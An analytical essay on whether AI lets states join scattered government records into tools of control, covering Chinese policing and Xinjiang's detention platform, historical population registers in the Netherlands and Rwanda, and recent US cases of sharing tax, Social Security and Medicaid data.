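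Chinese police have begun to use language models as well as cameras, but the evidence rarely shows how extensively. ASPI's *The party's AI* (2025) draws on procurement documents, company filings, job advertisements and tests of the models. It describes language models and other AI automating censorship and helping the authorities suppress dissent before it spreads. Procurement documents and job advertisements show that somebody wanted a system and was willing to pay for it, but usually not what it achieved.

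Weber focuses particularly on the models of DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou. He writes that they can help police search hundreds of thousands of cameras for, say, a person in a green hoodie. That would be a real advance, because face recognition works only if the police have a face to search for. He also thinks DeepSeek's models are cheap enough to support a broad rollout of agents. Both claims are about what the technology makes possible, and he doesn't report how many police forces use it this way.

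Much else is still at the proposal stage. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent for a system that would alert the police as soon as an incident began to develop, then analyze recordings of any incident it had missed. Over the previous year, state and private institutions across China had proposed similar systems. They wanted to feed AI data from street cameras, satellites, noise sensors, social media and social services reports. A system that combined all of these would need data from several bureaucracies, and a patent doesn't give its owner access to that data.

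Where AI is in regular use, people often make the final decision. Chinese police have a maxim for this, according to Weber, which is "digital assistants, not digital deciders". The Carnegie Endowment reports that censorship systems flag suspicious material and human reviewers then judge it, especially when it is ambiguous. Leaked documents about surveillance technology that China exports show that analysts also review its alerts and adjust its sensitivity.

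Anti-corruption work may be a better use for an agent that reads records, because corruption often shows up as a contradiction between two agencies' files, such as an official's declared assets and the property register. In October 2026 the Chinese scholar Lü Jingsheng published an article arguing that AI holds great promise for fighting corruption. Cowhig (2026), who translated it in *AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption*, comments that automated auditing can favour centralisation, but its effect depends on who controls the data and who decides what counts as abnormal. If a city's own discipline office does both, the software may never check the mayor's records.

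Local governments may also want AI mainly for their own convenience. In *Making Governance Agile*, Li analysed AI policies in Shenzhen, a Chinese pilot city for digital government, and found that they focused more on day-to-day services that benefit the administration internally than on strategic aims. The study didn't examine the systems officials built, but it suggests that helping Beijing see what happens in Shenzhen was not their priority.

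### Half a trillion data calls

China's biggest success in linking agencies' records is its national data-sharing hub, through which one agency's software can request data from another's. According to an official report summarised in GMT8 Press' *China's government data resource system has undergone systematic restructuring* (2025), the hub offers 32,000 types of data and has handled 54 billion requests.

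The second figure appears to be a mistranslation, and the true one is ten times larger. Chinese has a unit for 100 million, called *yi*, which is used for large numbers. A national data survey for 2024, in a version published by the Changzhi government, puts the total at more than 5,400 *yi* (540 billion), or nearly 400 calls for every person in China.

However, the number of calls measures traffic, and one licence application might generate several calls. A bureau that answers a million requests to confirm people's names adds a million to the total, even if it refuses every request for their phone numbers.

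The total number of calls has barely changed since the survey. China Central Television's *China Accelerates the Opening and Sharing of Public Data* (2026) put it at more than 550 billion in August 2026. If counting began when the national platform opened in 2017, the hub averaged roughly 70 billion calls a year up to 2024. An increase of only about 10 billion since then would mean that sharing slowed drastically just as language models spread through government. More likely, officials have been repeating rounded or outdated totals. Either way, the figures show no surge in sharing that AI might have caused.

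Most of the hub's foundations are older than today's language models. The central government's *Plan for Advancing National Government Informatisation* (2021) reports that China built the national exchange system and merged many small, scattered systems and websites from 2016 to 2020. An internal government network already connected every mainland province with 122 central bodies. The plan also reports that China had risen to ninth in the world for online government services. According to GMT8 Press, it ranked eleventh in 2024.

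More recent projects have followed the same approach. Between 2021 and 2025 the transport ministry built a platform with nearly 500 valuable datasets, which supports 35 of its systems, according to Science and Technology Daily's *"Data Elements ×" Three-Year Action Plan* (2026). The ministry connected the platform to the national exchange and collected 2.9 billion records. On the Yangtze, more than ten departments with responsibilities such as ports, shipping safety and water levels now supply data through a common interface. Governments were building common interfaces before AI agents existed, and the departments had to agree to use this one.

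Record counts are a poor measure of how integrated a government is. Chuzhou has pooled 26 billion records, about nine times as many as the national transport ministry, but presumably doesn't hold nine times as much information. It may count every update to a file as a new record, or include readings from machines.

Language models might help more with material that the hub can't easily handle. In the 2024 survey, only 18.7 per cent of the data stored in China was structured, meaning held in defined fields. The rest includes text, images and video. The survey covers companies and personal devices as well as government, so the share in government offices could be quite different. But an agency that shares all its tables may still hold a large archive that no other agency's software can query.

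### Has it produced results?

The boldest claim about results comes from the state press. Ji (2026), in *AI-empowered safety*, reports that criminal cases in China fell by 12.8 per cent in 2025 and calls AI a main driver of the country's growing safety. The national fall can't show how much AI contributed, because policing, the economy and the way officers record crime could all have changed in the same year. A better test would compare crime in cities just before and just after they adopted a system, as Greenstone and colleagues did with pollution monitors. It would also need crime data that didn't come from the police.

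According to Xing, Chuzhou reports that applicants for 35 common procedures make 94 per cent fewer trips to government offices, wait 68 per cent less time and submit 58 per cent fewer documents. If the numbers are roughly right, linking records has saved people a lot of trouble. But the city linked them by building databases of residents, companies, licences and maps, which is ordinary engineering.

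There is also some evidence of failure. In 2024 students in Zhengzhou began cycling overnight to Kaifeng, 65 kilometres away, to eat dumplings. The rides grew to tens of thousands of people. Weber writes that the authorities could use AI, drones and cameras to follow the craze for weeks, but its popularity still shocked them, and they abruptly stopped it in early November when bicycles blocked the highway. The students rode openly and waved national flags. Officials seem to have had enough information but misjudged what it meant, and better access to one another's databases would not have solved that problem.

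### Projects that exist mainly for show

Some projects may have been unlikely to work from the start. *Nothing but symbolic* (Zhang and Mora, 2023) reports a five-year study of a transport data system in a large Chinese city it calls Alpha. The city government wanted the system to combine data from public bodies and private companies, removing the barriers between them. The system fell short, and the researchers think this was partly because it reflected the national government's assumptions more than the city's needs.

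They call what they observed "symbolic compliance". Local officials and companies did what the national programme required while knowing it wouldn't produce the improvements Beijing expected. Soviet ministries responded similarly to the Kuntsevo standard, though the motives may differ, because people in Alpha had too little freedom to adapt the national design to local problems.

The study covered only one city and began before language models worked well. But the incentive remains. An official whose superiors want AI can satisfy them by buying it, and a chatbot is easier to show to visiting leaders than a corrected database.

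People in the industry make similar complaints. In remarks published by Peking University (2025), Yuan Yue, the chairman of a data company, criticised the habit of building systems and neglecting their use, and called for an end to the inefficiency of city brain projects. He proposed a dedicated government budget for data and algorithms. A company like his could expect to benefit from that budget, which gave him a reason to describe existing projects as inefficient.

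The leadership evidently sees waste as a problem too. The *Digital Government Development Research Report* (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, 2025) lists several central documents aimed at it. One calls for officials to prevent and correct "face projects" in public services, meaning projects built to impress. Another orders tighter control of government phone apps to fight "formalism at the fingertips". The central government would have had little reason to issue these rules if such projects were rare, though the rules don't show how common they are.

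### Could local AI create new silos?

The same report cites central guidelines from October 2025 that require government bodies to coordinate and pool their deployment of language models. The requirement suggests that Beijing doesn't want every bureau to buy its own models.

AI agents could preserve the fragmentation between bureaus. When a bureau sets up an agent, it has to provide documents, explain its own codes and approve how the agent matches fields. The bureau may guard the results of that work as it guards its other resources. If the tax bureau and the social insurance fund each teach a separate agent what "unemployed" means, the government will have two conflicting agents as well as two databases. Officials could then defend the difference by citing their own agent's output.

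Nothing about language models requires Chinese agencies to buy them together, and past purchasing makes it more likely that they will buy them separately. ChinaFile found thousands of agencies buying surveillance equipment separately, and CSET reports that even a single local Sharp Eyes project in Fujian used products from Yitu, Huawei and Hikvision.

But silos made of language models should be easier to connect than incompatible databases, because two AI agents can exchange questions and answers in ordinary Chinese without a common data format. Many bureaus may also be running the same DeepSeek model. The bureaus still lack permission to read each other's files, though, and using the same model doesn't provide it. The evidence for new silos is also indirect so far, consisting of old buying habits and a guideline against repeating them.

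*Government Data Sharing Operation Mechanism* (Xu and Ma, 2023), by two engineers at the State Information Center, compares two ways of organising shared data. Copying everything into one place increases the security risk because it concentrates the data. Leaving the data with the departments makes sharing slow and unreliable, because each department has to respond to requests itself. AI agents could make the second arrangement faster where a department already offers its data through an interface, but they would do little about a department that takes three weeks to approve a request.

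Fujian has tried to combine the two. A design by the Fujian provincial government (2023) connects one provincial platform to ten city-level platforms and to the provincial departments' own systems. Agents working across bureaus could connect through this kind of layered structure, but officials and engineers had to build it.

### What joined the records

The available cases differ in what did the joining and in how good the evidence is:

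| What was joined | How | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Video, faces and vehicles on police platforms | Image recognition, after police and party orders to connect the cameras | Technical articles and purchases, in CSET's account |
| Data around Beijing and around Shanghai | Cooperation between provincial governments; AI's part is unclear | Weber's description |
| Agencies on the national hub | Central orders and standard interfaces | Official totals |
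| Yangtze shipping data | A common interface | China Central Television |
| Chuzhou's 60 organisations | City databases | Official figures, in Xing's article |
| City services in Yichang and Wuyishan | AI agents | Articles about the launch |

Image recognition is the most plausible example of AI joining records that people could not have joined by hand, because no police force could identify every face in its footage. Somebody still had to order the owners of the cameras to connect them. The civil systems mostly combined tables, which older software could already do once the departments cooperated.

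Language models have had little time to change this, and the public evidence may understate what agencies have done with them. Chuzhou publicises its success because shorter queues are popular, but a police bureau that used an AI agent to read petitions alongside hotel records would have good reason to keep it secret.

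## Do joined records bring more control, and would it last?

A government that has joined its records still has to act on them. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department whose software identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist, but the department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the findings. A police force with the same problem could have complete, accurate files and control people no better than before. But officials did act on joined records in the German-occupied Netherlands and, more recently, in the Chinese region of Xinjiang.

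### Population registers in occupied Europe

In 1938 H. W. Methorst, the head of the Dutch statistics bureau, reported rapid progress on a register that would follow every resident "from cradle to grave". He expected it to simplify the work of town halls and help social researchers. Germany invaded two years later. By early 1941 J. L. Lentz, who now ran the registration office, had adapted the system to create special registers of Jews and Gypsies. According to *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001), these registers and the accompanying identity cards played an important part in capturing people whom the Germans then sent to the death camps.

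Jews in the Netherlands had the highest death rate in occupied western Europe, at 73 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in Belgium and 25 per cent in France. Healthy Algorithms (2020) quotes the writer Edwin Black, who found that German intentions in the Netherlands and France were nearly identical. But France was still trying to build a national system comparable to the Dutch one. René Carmille set up a statistics service for the Vichy government only in 1941, and Significance describes his proposal for a census that would, among other things, identify all Jews.

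The register may not explain the whole gap, because the countries differed in other ways. The Netherlands had a civilian occupation government instead of a military one. It was the most densely populated country in western Europe, with little forest to hide in, and most of Amsterdam's Jews were poor, which made it harder for them to flee. EHRI's *General Introduction Part II* explains that in all three countries the Germans left daily administration to local civil servants wherever possible, though how eagerly those civil servants worked may have varied. *Order as a Premise for Destruction*, a book review published by the Museum of Tolerance, puts more weight on the people who ran the record-keeping machines than on the machines.

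A comparison within the Netherlands is more informative, because the landscape and the occupation government were the same for everyone. Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere had a lower death rate than Dutch Jews, although they presumably had fewer friends and neighbours to help them. Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that the refugees, unlike most Dutch Jews, had avoided registering. The comparison isn't conclusive, since people who had already fled the Nazis may also have been quicker to hide.

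In *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden*, Tammes (2009) writes that many historians consider registration an essential step in the persecution of Jews, and contrasts this with the weaker hypothesis that it was a useful aid. The weaker hypothesis seems safer because, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Locating the Victims*, the search for victims did not rely on modern technology, and people denounced Jews in hiding for money or other rewards.

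The Dutch register was already a single system, and the Germans could use it through one cooperative official, Lentz. Seltzer and Anderson examined several such cases and concluded that statisticians cooperated more out of professional zeal and for career opportunities than out of ideology or fear. An AI agent could assemble a similar list from the records of agencies that had never planned one, perhaps without the help of an official like Lentz. But the state would still need police officers to make arrests and informers to find people in hiding.

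### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang, in China's north-west. In late 2016 the authorities there began a campaign of mass detention, and credible estimates later put the number of people in "political education" camps at up to a million. One of the campaign's main tools was the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system that collects data on everyone in the region.

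Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in 2019, examines a copy of the app that officers used to communicate with the platform. Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered the app. Its work revealed the tasks officers received through the platform, but much less about how the central system worked.

The platform drew on cameras, checkpoints, parcel deliveries, petrol stations, electricity meters and devices that detect nearby phones and computers. Radio Free Asia's *China Sets Up 'Big Data' System For Preventive Policing in Xinjiang* also lists bank and health records. The authorities linked much of this information to national identity numbers, so they didn't need a language model to work out which records were about the same person.

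Much of the platform's logic seems to have been simple. It prompted an officer to investigate if the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner, or if somebody used an unusual amount of electricity, stayed abroad "for too long" or had a relative with a new phone number. The platform's app listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared the platform with five other AI systems and found that it used advanced image recognition to collect data but relied on simple rules to decide whom to detain.

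An officer who received an electricity alert had to find out the reason and choose it from a menu that included new appliances, renovation and farming. The officer then decided whether the police should investigate further. Mistakes in the records could frighten people into doing things that looked more suspicious. One woman told Human Rights Watch that an official had phoned her mother and asked how long she had used her number. When the mother said 11 years, the official accused her of lying and said it was seven. The mother panicked, hung up and got a new SIM card using her son's identity card. Two days later, the authorities detained the mother and son for buying the card and using it to call the daughter abroad.

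Leaked documents show that the platform produced 24,412 names in one week of June 2017, according to ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists. Officials sent 15,683 of these people to camps and formally arrested another 706. The Irish Times' *China Cables* adds that officials put 2,096 under preventive surveillance. Of the 18,485 people in these three groups, 89 per cent were detained, so the human check spared very few. Some of the others weren't detained because officials couldn't find them, or because they had died and somebody else was using their identity cards.

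The platform also needed a large workforce. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 officials from government offices, state companies and public institutions to visit households and collect information, some of it for the platform. That is one official for every 65 Turkic Muslims in the region, not counting the police. These officials did more than answer alerts, and they may not all have served at the same time. But one complained that colleagues were working so hard to keep up with the platform that their eyes were red. The app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, and those from ethnic minorities risked detention if their superiors thought them disloyal. Human Rights Watch doubted that the authorities could sustain so much labour-intensive investigation, though it expected them to automate some of it.

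The platform's integration of records had limits. When it lost track of somebody's phone or vehicle, officers could choose from a set of explanations, one of which was that the person or vehicle had left Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch infers that the platform may not have been connected to its counterparts elsewhere in China, which would have shown where the person was. Like the cities that built working health codes, Xinjiang had a single authority that could make its agencies contribute records, and the integration may not have extended beyond that authority's jurisdiction.

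Sheena Greitens's research suggests that better-informed security services use less violence because they can pick out individual opponents. But in Xinjiang, better information accompanied mass detention. The leadership seems to have wanted to detain whole categories of people, and officers had official written instructions that those "who ought to be taken, should be taken". Human Rights Watch (2020) obtained a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, most of whom the platform had flagged for lawful everyday behaviour.

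### What false alarms cost

Even a platform much more accurate than Xinjiang's would flag mostly innocent people, like the system in Anastasopoulos and Lian's example. Suppose a region has 10 million people, the government is looking for 1,000 of them, and its test is right 99 per cent of the time, both for those 1,000 and for everyone else. The test would flag 990 targets and 99,990 other people. A police force that has to justify its arrests in court could do little with such a list.

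A government that doesn't care about the 99,990 innocent people flagged may be pleased with the test, which narrowed a search of 10 million people to about 1 per cent of them and missed only ten targets. Detaining everyone on the list would mean locking up a much smaller share of the population than was detained in Xinjiang. The errors may even help to keep people obedient. The analyst Samantha Hoffman told ICIJ that state terror works partly because "you don't know when you're not OK". People who can't tell what the police consider suspicious may avoid anything that might seem suspicious.

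But false alarms also take up officials' time. If an official can investigate five people a day, 1,000 officials would need about 20 days to work through the list, and they would have to start again whenever the government repeated the test.

Punishing innocent people also weakens the reason to obey. This test flags 99 per cent of people who resist and 1 per cent of those who obey, so giving up resistance lowers a person's risk of being flagged by 98 percentage points. If vaguer rules flagged 60 per cent of people who resist and 20 per cent of everyone else, giving up resistance would lower the risk by only 40 points.

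The government may also create new opponents. If 2 per cent of the 99,990 turned against it because of how officials treated them, it would have about 2,000 new opponents, twice the number of people it was looking for. Their relatives might add more. This opposition could take years to appear, while an officer's superiors may count detentions every week.

AI agents could rule out false alarms before officials visit anyone. An agent that received the electricity alert might find a receipt for a new heater and close the case. If agents cleared 90 per cent of the innocent people on the list, officials would have almost 90 per cent fewer cases to investigate. This would make a small force far more effective, but only if the government wanted precision, and officials in Xinjiang seldom cleared people when they had the chance.

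### Informers and sudden crowds

Minxin Pei thinks China's surveillance depends more on the people who watch and visit others than on technology. He estimates that 16 million citizens, or about one in every 88 people, inform for the state (WBUR, 2024). Pei told The Diplomat that China has only about 2 million uniformed police and probably 100,000 agents in the police ministry's domestic security branch. If China had as many secret police per person as East Germany did, it would have 8.4 million.

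In an essay excerpted by The Living Library, Pei writes that the system could not function without a network of this size. He argues in China Leadership Monitor that other autocracies can buy Chinese equipment but can't import the Communist Party, whose reach into society and the economy lets it recruit so many volunteers. This qualifies the idea that AI would help poorer authoritarian states the most, because they would still lack people to act on their joined records.

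The protests of November 2022 are a good test of Pei's view, because China's surveillance was already extensive. On 24 November a fire in a tower block in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, killed ten people, and many Chinese blamed the Covid lockdown. Thousands protested in several cities, with the largest crowds in Shanghai, more than 3,000 kilometres away. Weber calls them probably the largest protests against the government since 1989.

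Neither the cameras nor the informers prevented the protests. Many of the protesters had presumably given the police no earlier reason to watch them, and a database can't contain a plan that nobody has made yet. Protesters had covered their faces with masks and hats, but the police later traced them through their phones' locations and made mass arrests. Joined records may therefore help a government punish protesters, and perhaps deter later protests, even if they give no warning of the first one.

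Officials could see the Kaifeng bike rides growing in 2024 and still misjudged them. Weber thinks China's security officials feel they have mastered control of the internet but still struggle to prevent large crowds in the street.

A government can more easily act in advance against people it has already identified. Moscow's Sfera system, which uses facial recognition in the metro, draws on passport and public service records. By 2022, according to Sania and colleagues, the system had led to the detention of 141 residents for taking part in protests. People who had joined earlier protests also reported that police arrested them shortly before major holidays, when no protest had begun.

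### Facial recognition and later unrest

The best statistical evidence that surveillance technology reduces protest comes from *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They identified the contracts that local police and other security agencies signed with facial-recognition companies, and compared prefectures quarter by quarter.

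Prefectures bought more of the technology after unrest. About 18 additional incidents in a prefecture (one standard deviation) led to roughly 0.7 of an additional contract in the next quarter (0.20 standard deviations).

This might have been a coincidence if, say, fast-growing cities had both more protests and more money for cameras, so the researchers looked at unrest they could attribute to the weather. A thunderstorm can affect whether people gather that day, but it is unlikely to affect police budgets months later in any other way. With this method, the rise in purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

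They also used the weather to test whether the technology worked. Weather that usually makes unrest more likely had less effect in prefectures where the police had already bought more facial recognition. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not have this effect. That suggests the police's use of the technology reduced unrest, and that the result didn't simply reflect which prefectures were richer or more technically advanced.

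The study also found that police agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer staff, and that a larger share of the new jobs were skilled desk jobs. In these agencies, technology seems to have replaced some of the people Pei says the system depends on, though the study didn't count informers.

Facial recognition isn't the same as joined records, although some of the contracts came close. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. The data also end before the protests of November 2022, which broke out in cities that had been buying such equipment for years. Beraja and colleagues say their findings don't mean China owes its stability mainly to AI. The technology may make protests less frequent but still leave the state vulnerable to a rare nationwide one.

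### Can machines supply the missing hands?

Weber accepts that Chinese surveillance still relies on human enforcers, but expects machines to take over much of their work. In his view the system can already gather and analyze information but lacks the physical means to act on it. Drones can already follow protesters around a city. He imagines a self-driving car that locks its doors and takes a dissident to a police station. In March 2025 the police in Hangzhou's Binjiang district introduced a humanoid robot called Bin Xiaoxin, which works alongside drones, driverless cars and four-legged robots.

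When Weber wrote in 2025, Chinese police robots could identify suspicious behaviour but had no authority to arrest anyone. AI agents are closer to replacing some officials than these robots are. They could make the phone calls, fill in the forms and work through the menus that exhausted staff in Xinjiang. They could also stop people remotely wherever movement depends on a digital permit or ticket. Officials have already used such controls remotely in Zhengzhou, where five of them gave 1,317 bank depositors red health codes without sending anyone to their homes.

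Informers would be harder to replace. Pei notes that high-tech surveillance mainly picks up what people do in public, whereas a neighbour may hear what a family says at dinner. A government could learn more by reading private messages, but the people it most wants to catch are likely to be careful about what they write.

### How authoritarian regimes end

Better control doesn't necessarily mean a longer-lasting regime, because revolt is only one of the ways in which regimes end. Joined records would affect each of them differently:

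| How a regime ends | What joined records could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Split among the elite | Reveal plotters' meetings, payments and troop movements | The plotters might control the system |
| Succession | Help a chosen heir watch rivals | Rivals would compete for the system when the ruler died |
| Revolt | Identify organisers and punish people afterwards | Large crowds can form without organisers |
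| Economic failure | Expose hidden debts and false reports | Leaders could still choose bad policies |
| Outside force | Help to find foreign agents | An invader could win and seize the records |

Weber cites research showing that regimes that use digital repression last longer than those that don't. This may be partly because strong, wealthy regimes can more easily afford it. He also notes that East Germany's secret police collected more than their analysts could read, a problem that AI could now solve. But reading every file probably would not have saved the regime in 1989, when the Soviet Union would no longer send troops to keep it in power.

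Simple arithmetic shows how much difference joined records might make. Suppose a regime has a 0.6 per cent chance each year of ending in each of the five ways, or about 3 per cent in total. If those risks stay constant, it will last 33 years on average (1 ÷ 0.03). If joined records halved the risks of elite splits and revolt, the total would fall to 2.4 per cent and the average would rise to 42 years, or to 56 years if they removed both risks completely. For the regime to last 1,000 years on average, the total would have to be 0.1 per cent, so all five risks would have to fall sharply.

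The percentages are invented, and the risks aren't really separate. An economic crisis can cause a revolt, and a succession struggle can split the elite, so a tool that prevented one risk might help with others. But joined records could also create new dangers, such as a rebellion by the people who run the system.

### The case for permanent entrenchment

Several writers think AI could eventually reduce all of these risks. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that totalitarian rule softened in the Soviet Union and China largely because Stalin's and Mao's successors were less committed to it. Technology that exposed disloyalty or greatly extended rulers' lives might remove this weakness. A world government would remove another, because its subjects would have no freer country to compare with their own.

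Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that an institution run by AI systems could pursue the same aims for millions of years. An AI system doesn't grow old, and it can keep exact copies of its goals and check them for changes. The institution would have no succession problem, since no ruler would need to die, and it would have no human soldiers or officials who might change sides.

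Bullock and colleagues borrow an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, that free societies occupy a "narrow corridor" between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. Artificial general intelligence could push a society out of the corridor towards what Bullock and colleagues call a "despotic Leviathan", partly by automating decisions that officials now make at their own discretion. An official in Xinjiang could, at least in principle, have refused to send a neighbour to a camp, but nobody would have that chance if AI made the decision.

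These arguments depend on AI that does far more than read and reconcile records. Caplan's requires a solution to succession, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's requires machines that can run and defend a state. Joined records might help a regime survive until it had such machines, but records alone would leave the regime dependent on an heir, an army and an economy.

Advanced AI could also weaken the regime that uses it. Bullock and colleagues warn that it might produce an "absent Leviathan" if private groups became so capable that the state lost its authority. Veitch argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that even the strictest authoritarian governments may be unable to control autonomous AI. But Weber warns that if China's leaders avoided that risk by leaving the important decisions to people, one of those people could make a fatal mistake.

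A ruler who solved that problem could still fall to a foreign army or a rival, who would inherit the records. Rwanda's population register outlasted the governments that used it. In the 1930s the Belgian colonial administration used it to help fix people's identities as Hutu or Tutsi, in support of a policy that favoured the Tutsi. According to Seltzer and Anderson, the register kept operating after the Belgians switched their support to the Hutu in 1959, and again after independence in 1962. Local offices were still sending the capital monthly reports that classified residents by ethnicity when the genocide began in April 1994, and the perpetrators used information from the register to plan the killings.

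## Can law keep records apart once AI can join them?

The Belgian officials who used Rwanda's register in the 1930s could not have known who would use it sixty years later. Some democracies have tried to reduce the risk from unknown future users by keeping certain records apart, mostly through laws. Many of those laws date from a time when joining records was slow and expensive.

### Records kept apart on purpose

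In 1965 a committee of economists led by Richard Ruggles proposed a national data centre for the United States, so that researchers could combine the statistics that different agencies held. The economists needed records detailed enough to match, though they weren't interested in individuals. At congressional hearings in 1966, critics warned of a dossier on every American, and Congress never funded the centre. Paul Baran, an engineer whose ideas helped shape the internet, told the hearings that separate computers could also threaten privacy if somebody connected them. An AI agent that queries eight agencies' databases would connect them in much the same way, even if the records stayed where they were.

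Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974, a few months after Watergate forced President Nixon to resign. The act bars federal agencies from disclosing a person's record without that person's written consent, with some exceptions. One allows disclosure for a "routine use", meaning a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. Agencies write their own lists of routine uses and have often defined them broadly.

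In 1977, the US government began comparing welfare rolls with its own payroll to find employees who were claiming benefits improperly. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 allowed such comparisons but slowed them down by requiring agencies to sign a written agreement stating the purpose and have an internal board approve it. Before cutting off anyone's benefits, agencies generally have to verify the match and let the person contest it. The act exempts many matches made for law enforcement or tax purposes.

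In 1989 the Supreme Court named another kind of protection, the "practical obscurity" of scattered records. Journalists had asked the FBI for its summary of one man's criminal history. Most of the arrests and convictions in such a summary were already public, but the records were spread among courthouses and police stations around the country. The court let the FBI withhold the summary because the man had a privacy interest in keeping his records obscure. An AI agent could remove that obscurity by searching every courthouse whose files are online. The ruling does little to protect people from the government itself, because it concerned what the FBI had to give the public, and the FBI kept its summary.

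Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went further in 1983, after more than a thousand people filed complaints about a planned census. The court allowed the census but struck down a plan to let local authorities use the answers to correct their population registers. It held that people have a right to "informational self-determination", which lets them decide, in principle, who may use their data and for what. It reasoned that no personal data are trivial once computers can combine them. But the ruling did not keep German records apart for good. In 2021 parliament passed a law allowing dozens of registers to use the tax number as a common identifier.

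### The order against information silos

On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. Its stated purpose is to reduce duplication and detect overpayments and fraud. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the order directed agency heads to give federal officials "full and prompt access" to unclassified records and to let agencies consolidate them.

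The order also covered data from state programmes that receive federal money, even if a private company stores it. But it required access only "to the maximum extent consistent with law", according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos* (2025). The privacy statutes therefore still applied, and a president can't repeal them by executive order. A later president can revoke the order, but in December 2025 a Republican congresswoman introduced a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, *H.R. 6749* (2025), that would turn it into law.

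The government then joined several sets of records, some under separate orders and agreements. These cases help test how far a leader can get without advanced AI.

### Tax records

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) find people it suspected of living in the country unlawfully. In July 2025 the IRS began processing requests for the last known addresses of up to 1.28 million people (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*, Reuters). Since Watergate, Congress has let the IRS share taxpayers' information with other agencies only under strict conditions. One condition required ICE to supply the taxpayer's address with its request.

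The IRS checked only whether the address field contained a five- or nine-digit number, which didn't have to be a real postal code. By the time a judge blocked the arrangement, the IRS had shared 47,289 records with ICE, less than 4 per cent of the maximum ICE had asked for.

A federal appeals court unanimously upheld that November 2025 decision on 8 September 2026, according to *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* (Bramwell, 2026). The injunction is preliminary. Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports that the court found the arrangement likely to be illegal, so the case could continue. Judge Cornelia Pillard objected that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review".

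Counting the digits in a postal code doesn't require AI, but an AI agent might have made the arrangement harder to challenge. It could have looked for a plausible address for each person in other databases, compared it with the tax file and written a separate justification for every request. It is unclear whether that would count as individual review. Privacy law has often relied on the fact that an agency can't afford careful paperwork on a million people, and AI agents could make it cheap.

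### Social Security records

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs a system called SAVE, which Congress created in 1986 to check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. For decades SAVE mainly searched the department's own records, usually for one person at a time. In March 2025 Trump ordered the department to help states check whether voters were citizens, and ordered the Social Security Administration to open its records for those checks.

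The new system was running two months later. The D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) explains how it works. A state uploads a list of names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers. DHS passes the list to the Social Security Administration, whose system returns a true-or-false result for each field and an indicator of citizenship. If the state supplied only part of a Social Security number, DHS receives the full one for its own files.

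This is ordinary record linkage with a shared number. China also had a shared number, but it needed more than two years to get its regions to share health-code colours nationwide. SAVE was easier because it connected two federal agencies under the same president.

The League of Women Voters and other groups sued. According to the Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), they argued that the new system broke the confidentiality rules in the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act. The government replied that an immigration statute authorised it to use the records anyway. A district judge set the new system aside in June 2026. On 4 September the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that ruling, partly because the government had raised its main arguments too late.

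The Supreme Court suspended it three weeks later, which PBS News' *Supreme Court lets Trump administration use revamped federal voter eligibility database* (2026) calls a temporary win for Trump. This let the new system operate before the November elections while the appeal continued. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson and two colleagues dissented. Knutson's *Supreme Court revives DHS use of flawed immigration database for voter purges* (2026) reports that Jackson wrote that burdening even a few lawful voters outweighed any harm to the government.

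Texas, the first state to use the new system, reported 2,724 "potential noncitizens" on its voter roll. County officials later confirmed that at least 578 of them, or 21 per cent, were citizens. Texas has about 18 million registered voters, so SAVE wrongly flagged roughly one in 30,000. That error rate would be excellent for most record linkage, but so few noncitizens are registered that at least a fifth of the list was still wrong. Knutson writes for Democracy Docket, which opposes the programme, but the figures come from the Texas government. The state's attorney general nevertheless told the Supreme Court that SAVE had been "transformational".

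The president could give orders to Social Security officials but not to the states, which run elections. The Justice Department describes SAVE as voluntary, but Knutson reports that DHS tried to make states use it as a condition of receiving disaster and anti-terrorism funding.

### Medicaid records

Officials at Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, also gave ICE data on millions of people. They did so improperly, and ICE passed the data on to the data analytics company Palantir, as Joffe-Block (2026) reported in July 2026 in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*. AI may have played a larger part here than in the other two cases, since Palantir sells software that combines databases and can run language models on them.

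Court filings in a case brought by Democratic-led states revealed the transfer. In September, the judge in California told 22 states and the government to agree on the scope of his injunction limiting the use of Medicaid data for immigration enforcement. According to Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*, he was unsure how the injunction should apply to people brought to the country as children who have temporary protection from deportation.

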